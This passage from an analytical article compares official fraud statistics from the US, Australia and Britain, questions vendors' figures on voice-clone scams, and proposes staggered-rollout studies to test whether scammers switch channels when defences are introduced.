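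The breakdown is also incomplete. The crime types in the FBI's AI tables add up to 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, which leaves a gap of 8,868 complaints and $95 million that the FBI does not explain.

It also doesn't separate voice from video. Its description of business email compromise mentions both AI-written emails and cloned voices, but it gives one total for the two. The closest it comes to a figure for voice is the one for "distress" scams, in which someone imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to these in 2025, about 0.6% of the AI-related total. Even in these scams, the evidence of cloning is usually the victim's own impression, as it was in the fake kidnapping in California.

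### Fraud by channel in Australia

Australia publishes official figures on how scammers first contacted their victims. The figures come from Scamwatch, a government reporting service run by the National Anti-Scam Centre. The centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) gives losses for 2024 and 2025.

| First contact | Losses in 2024 | Losses in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, including social media and apps | A$130.1m | A$158.5m | A$28.4m more |
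| Phone call | A$107.2m | A$72.5m | A$34.7m less |
| Text message | A$14.0m | A$17.9m | A$3.9m more |

Reports of text scams fell from 77,365 to 29,058, even though losses rose. Phone companies have had to block suspected scam calls since 2020 and later had to block scam texts too. CHOICE's *Scams getting worse where new protections won’t apply* (2026), an article by an Australian consumer group, interprets the figures as scammers moving from calls and texts to online contact.

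If phone scammers caused the whole increase in online and text losses, the displacement ratio would be about 0.93, so the country would have gained very little. But much online fraud has no phone equivalent. More Australians reported losing money to shopping scams than to any other kind, and these scams can work through a fake shop without any phone calls.

Phone losses also fell mostly because the average loss was smaller. The number of people who reported losing money after a call fell by only 8%, while the average loss fell from about A$49,000 to A$36,000. A few very large frauds in 2024 could account for much of that difference. Scamwatch receives reports of only about an eighth of the losses in the centre's combined figures, so a change in who reports to it could look like a change in crime.

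Phone scammers seem to have had less success in Australia in the same year that Mandiant found attackers having more success by phone. The findings are compatible because Mandiant investigates attacks on organisations, while Scamwatch hears mostly from individuals. But whether voice fraud appears to be growing could depend on which source a reader consults.

Figures for early 2026 don't show whether attackers are switching. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down* (2026) puts losses reported to Scamwatch in the first three months at A$76.7 million, 17% less than a year earlier. Online contact accounted for about half, compared with 47% in 2025. The centre warns against concluding much from one quarter. It also doesn't say how many of the online scams used a faked face or voice, so a celebrity deepfake and a fake shoe shop are counted together.

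### Britain's growing "unknown" category

British banks collect similar figures on payments that customers were tricked into making. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking trade body, shows where victims in a subset of closed cases said these frauds began.

| Where the fraud began | Share of losses, 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 36% | 30% | 29% | 32% |
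| Phone calls and texts | 45% | 43% | 36% | 28% |
| Email | 12% | 11% | 10% | 7% |
| Other | 3% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Unknown | 4% | 11% | 18% | 24% |

The series cannot show whether phone fraud became more or less important. The share of losses that began with a call or text fell by 17 percentage points, but the unknown share rose by 20 points. If none of the unknown losses in 2025 began with a call or text, the true share was 28%. If all of them did, it was 52%, higher than in 2022.

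UK Finance's figures by type of fraud are more informative about impersonation. Banks recorded 197 cases of *CEO fraud*, in which someone poses as a boss to obtain a payment, in 2025, down from 277 in 2024 and 461 in 2021. Losses from CEO fraud halved in a year to £5.6 million. Losses to people posing as the police or a bank fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025, which UK Finance credits to public warnings.

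Voice cloning became much cheaper over those four years, so these figures are evidence against a large wave of CEO fraud using cloned voices in Britain. They don't rule out a smaller switch to voice cloning. Fraudsters could be cloning more voices while better payment checks stop more of the transfers, and the banks' categories don't separate fraud by phone from fraud by email. The annual totals are also so small that a single fraud as large as Fideuram's would have raised Britain's CEO-fraud losses for the year more than tenfold.

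### Why vendors' growth figures are weak evidence

Companies that sell security products often publish much more dramatic numbers. CrowdStrike, for example, reported that voice phishing rose by 442% between the first and second halves of 2024. A rise from 50 cases to 271 and one from 50,000 to 271,000 are both 442%, so readers can learn little from the percentage about the amount of fraud.

A vendor also sees only what happens to its own customers. If it gains customers or its software gets better at recognising clones, its count will rise even if fraudsters do nothing new. Customers may buy protection against voice clones because they have already had trouble with them. Outsiders usually can't check any of this, and the vendor has a commercial reason to choose the most alarming comparison. This applies to Mandiant too, although it publishes the same kind of breakdown every year, including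 results that don't make AI look especially dangerous.

The A$2.18 billion in the headline of Reverseau's *AI Voice-Clone Scams Drive $2.18B in Australian Losses for 2025* (2026) is the National Anti-Scam Centre's total for every kind of scam, including fake investments and undelivered goods. The article's warning about relatives' cloned voices draws on material from a company that sells personal alarms to older people. Losses from phone calls reported to Scamwatch fell by about a third in 2025.

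### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would follow a defence that banks adopt at different times, and record losses both on the route it protects and on other routes. Banks that had not yet adopted the defence would serve as a comparison, like the American cities that did not yet have LoJack.

Suppose 20 similar banks agree to install software that detects cloned voices on their phone lines. A lottery picks ten to start in January and the other ten in July. The table gives invented losses for each group in the six months before January and the six months after.

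| Group | Phone losses, before | Phone losses, after | Losses on other routes, before | Losses on other routes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start in January | €10m | €6m | €4m | €6m |
| Start in July | €10m | €11m | €4m | €5m |

In the first group, phone losses fell by €4 million and losses elsewhere rose by €2 million, which gives a displacement ratio of 0.5 if the software caused both changes. But at the waiting banks, which had no new defence, phone losses and losses elsewhere each rose by €1 million. If the protected banks would have seen the same rises without the software, it removed €5 million of phone losses and added €1 million elsewhere, a ratio of 0.2.

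However, fraudsters who fail at a protected bank may try one still waiting for the software. If that caused the waiting banks' entire €2 million increase, the software removed €4 million of losses and added €4 million, half of it at other banks. The ratio would be 1, and the software would not have reduced total losses. To test for this, the organisers could protect a quarter of the banks in one country and three-quarters in another. If fraudsters are moving between banks, losses at the waiting banks should rise more where most of their competitors are protected.

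For each fraud, the banks would have to record more than they usually do, including the channel of first contact, any later channels, and whether the fraudster imitated a particular person's face, voice or writing. They would also need to count failed attempts, because successful frauds could fall even as the number of calls grew. Experts could examine a random sample of recorded calls for signs of cloning, because neither victims nor detectors are reliable enough alone. The study should report the number of frauds as well as the money lost, so that one very large transfer does not distort the result.

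### A rollout that could supply the data

Banks could build such an experiment on a defence that Australia has been introducing in stages. Under its SMS Sender ID Register, which works much like Singapore's, phone companies will label texts from unregistered names and eventually block them. By the end of 2025, a pilot covered 71 sender names, and the register was due to become mandatory on 1 July 2026.

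Researchers could compare organisations in the pilot with similar ones that joined in July 2026, counting scams in each organisation's name by text, phone call, email and online message before and after it registered. If fake texts in a pilot bank's name fell while fake calls and emails rose faster than they did for banks outside the pilot, that would be good evidence of displacement. The National Anti-Scam Centre already records the contact method in Scamwatch reports, but researchers would also need to know which organisation the scammer had imitated.

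The comparison would be less reliable than if the pilot had chosen organisations at random. Scammers had already tried to use many of the 71 names, so the pilot included organisations with unusually bad problems, whose numbers might have improved anyway. Researchers could reduce this bias by matching each organisation with one that had suffered similar attacks but joined later.

A second opportunity may come from Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, a 2025 law that will impose duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms. The consumer group CHOICE objects that the government's plans leave out email providers, dating apps and online marketplaces, but these gaps would let researchers check whether scammers move to services without the new protections. If losses through dating apps rose soon after social networks had to act, and did not rise in comparable countries, scammers would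 probably have moved.

Both studies would measure movement between channels, and the texts in the first imitate an organisation's name rather than a person's voice. A test of switching from faces to voices would need a defence that covers only one of them. YouTube's face matching could provide that test if the company published how many fakes of each enrolled person showed their face and how many used only their voice, before and after they signed up.
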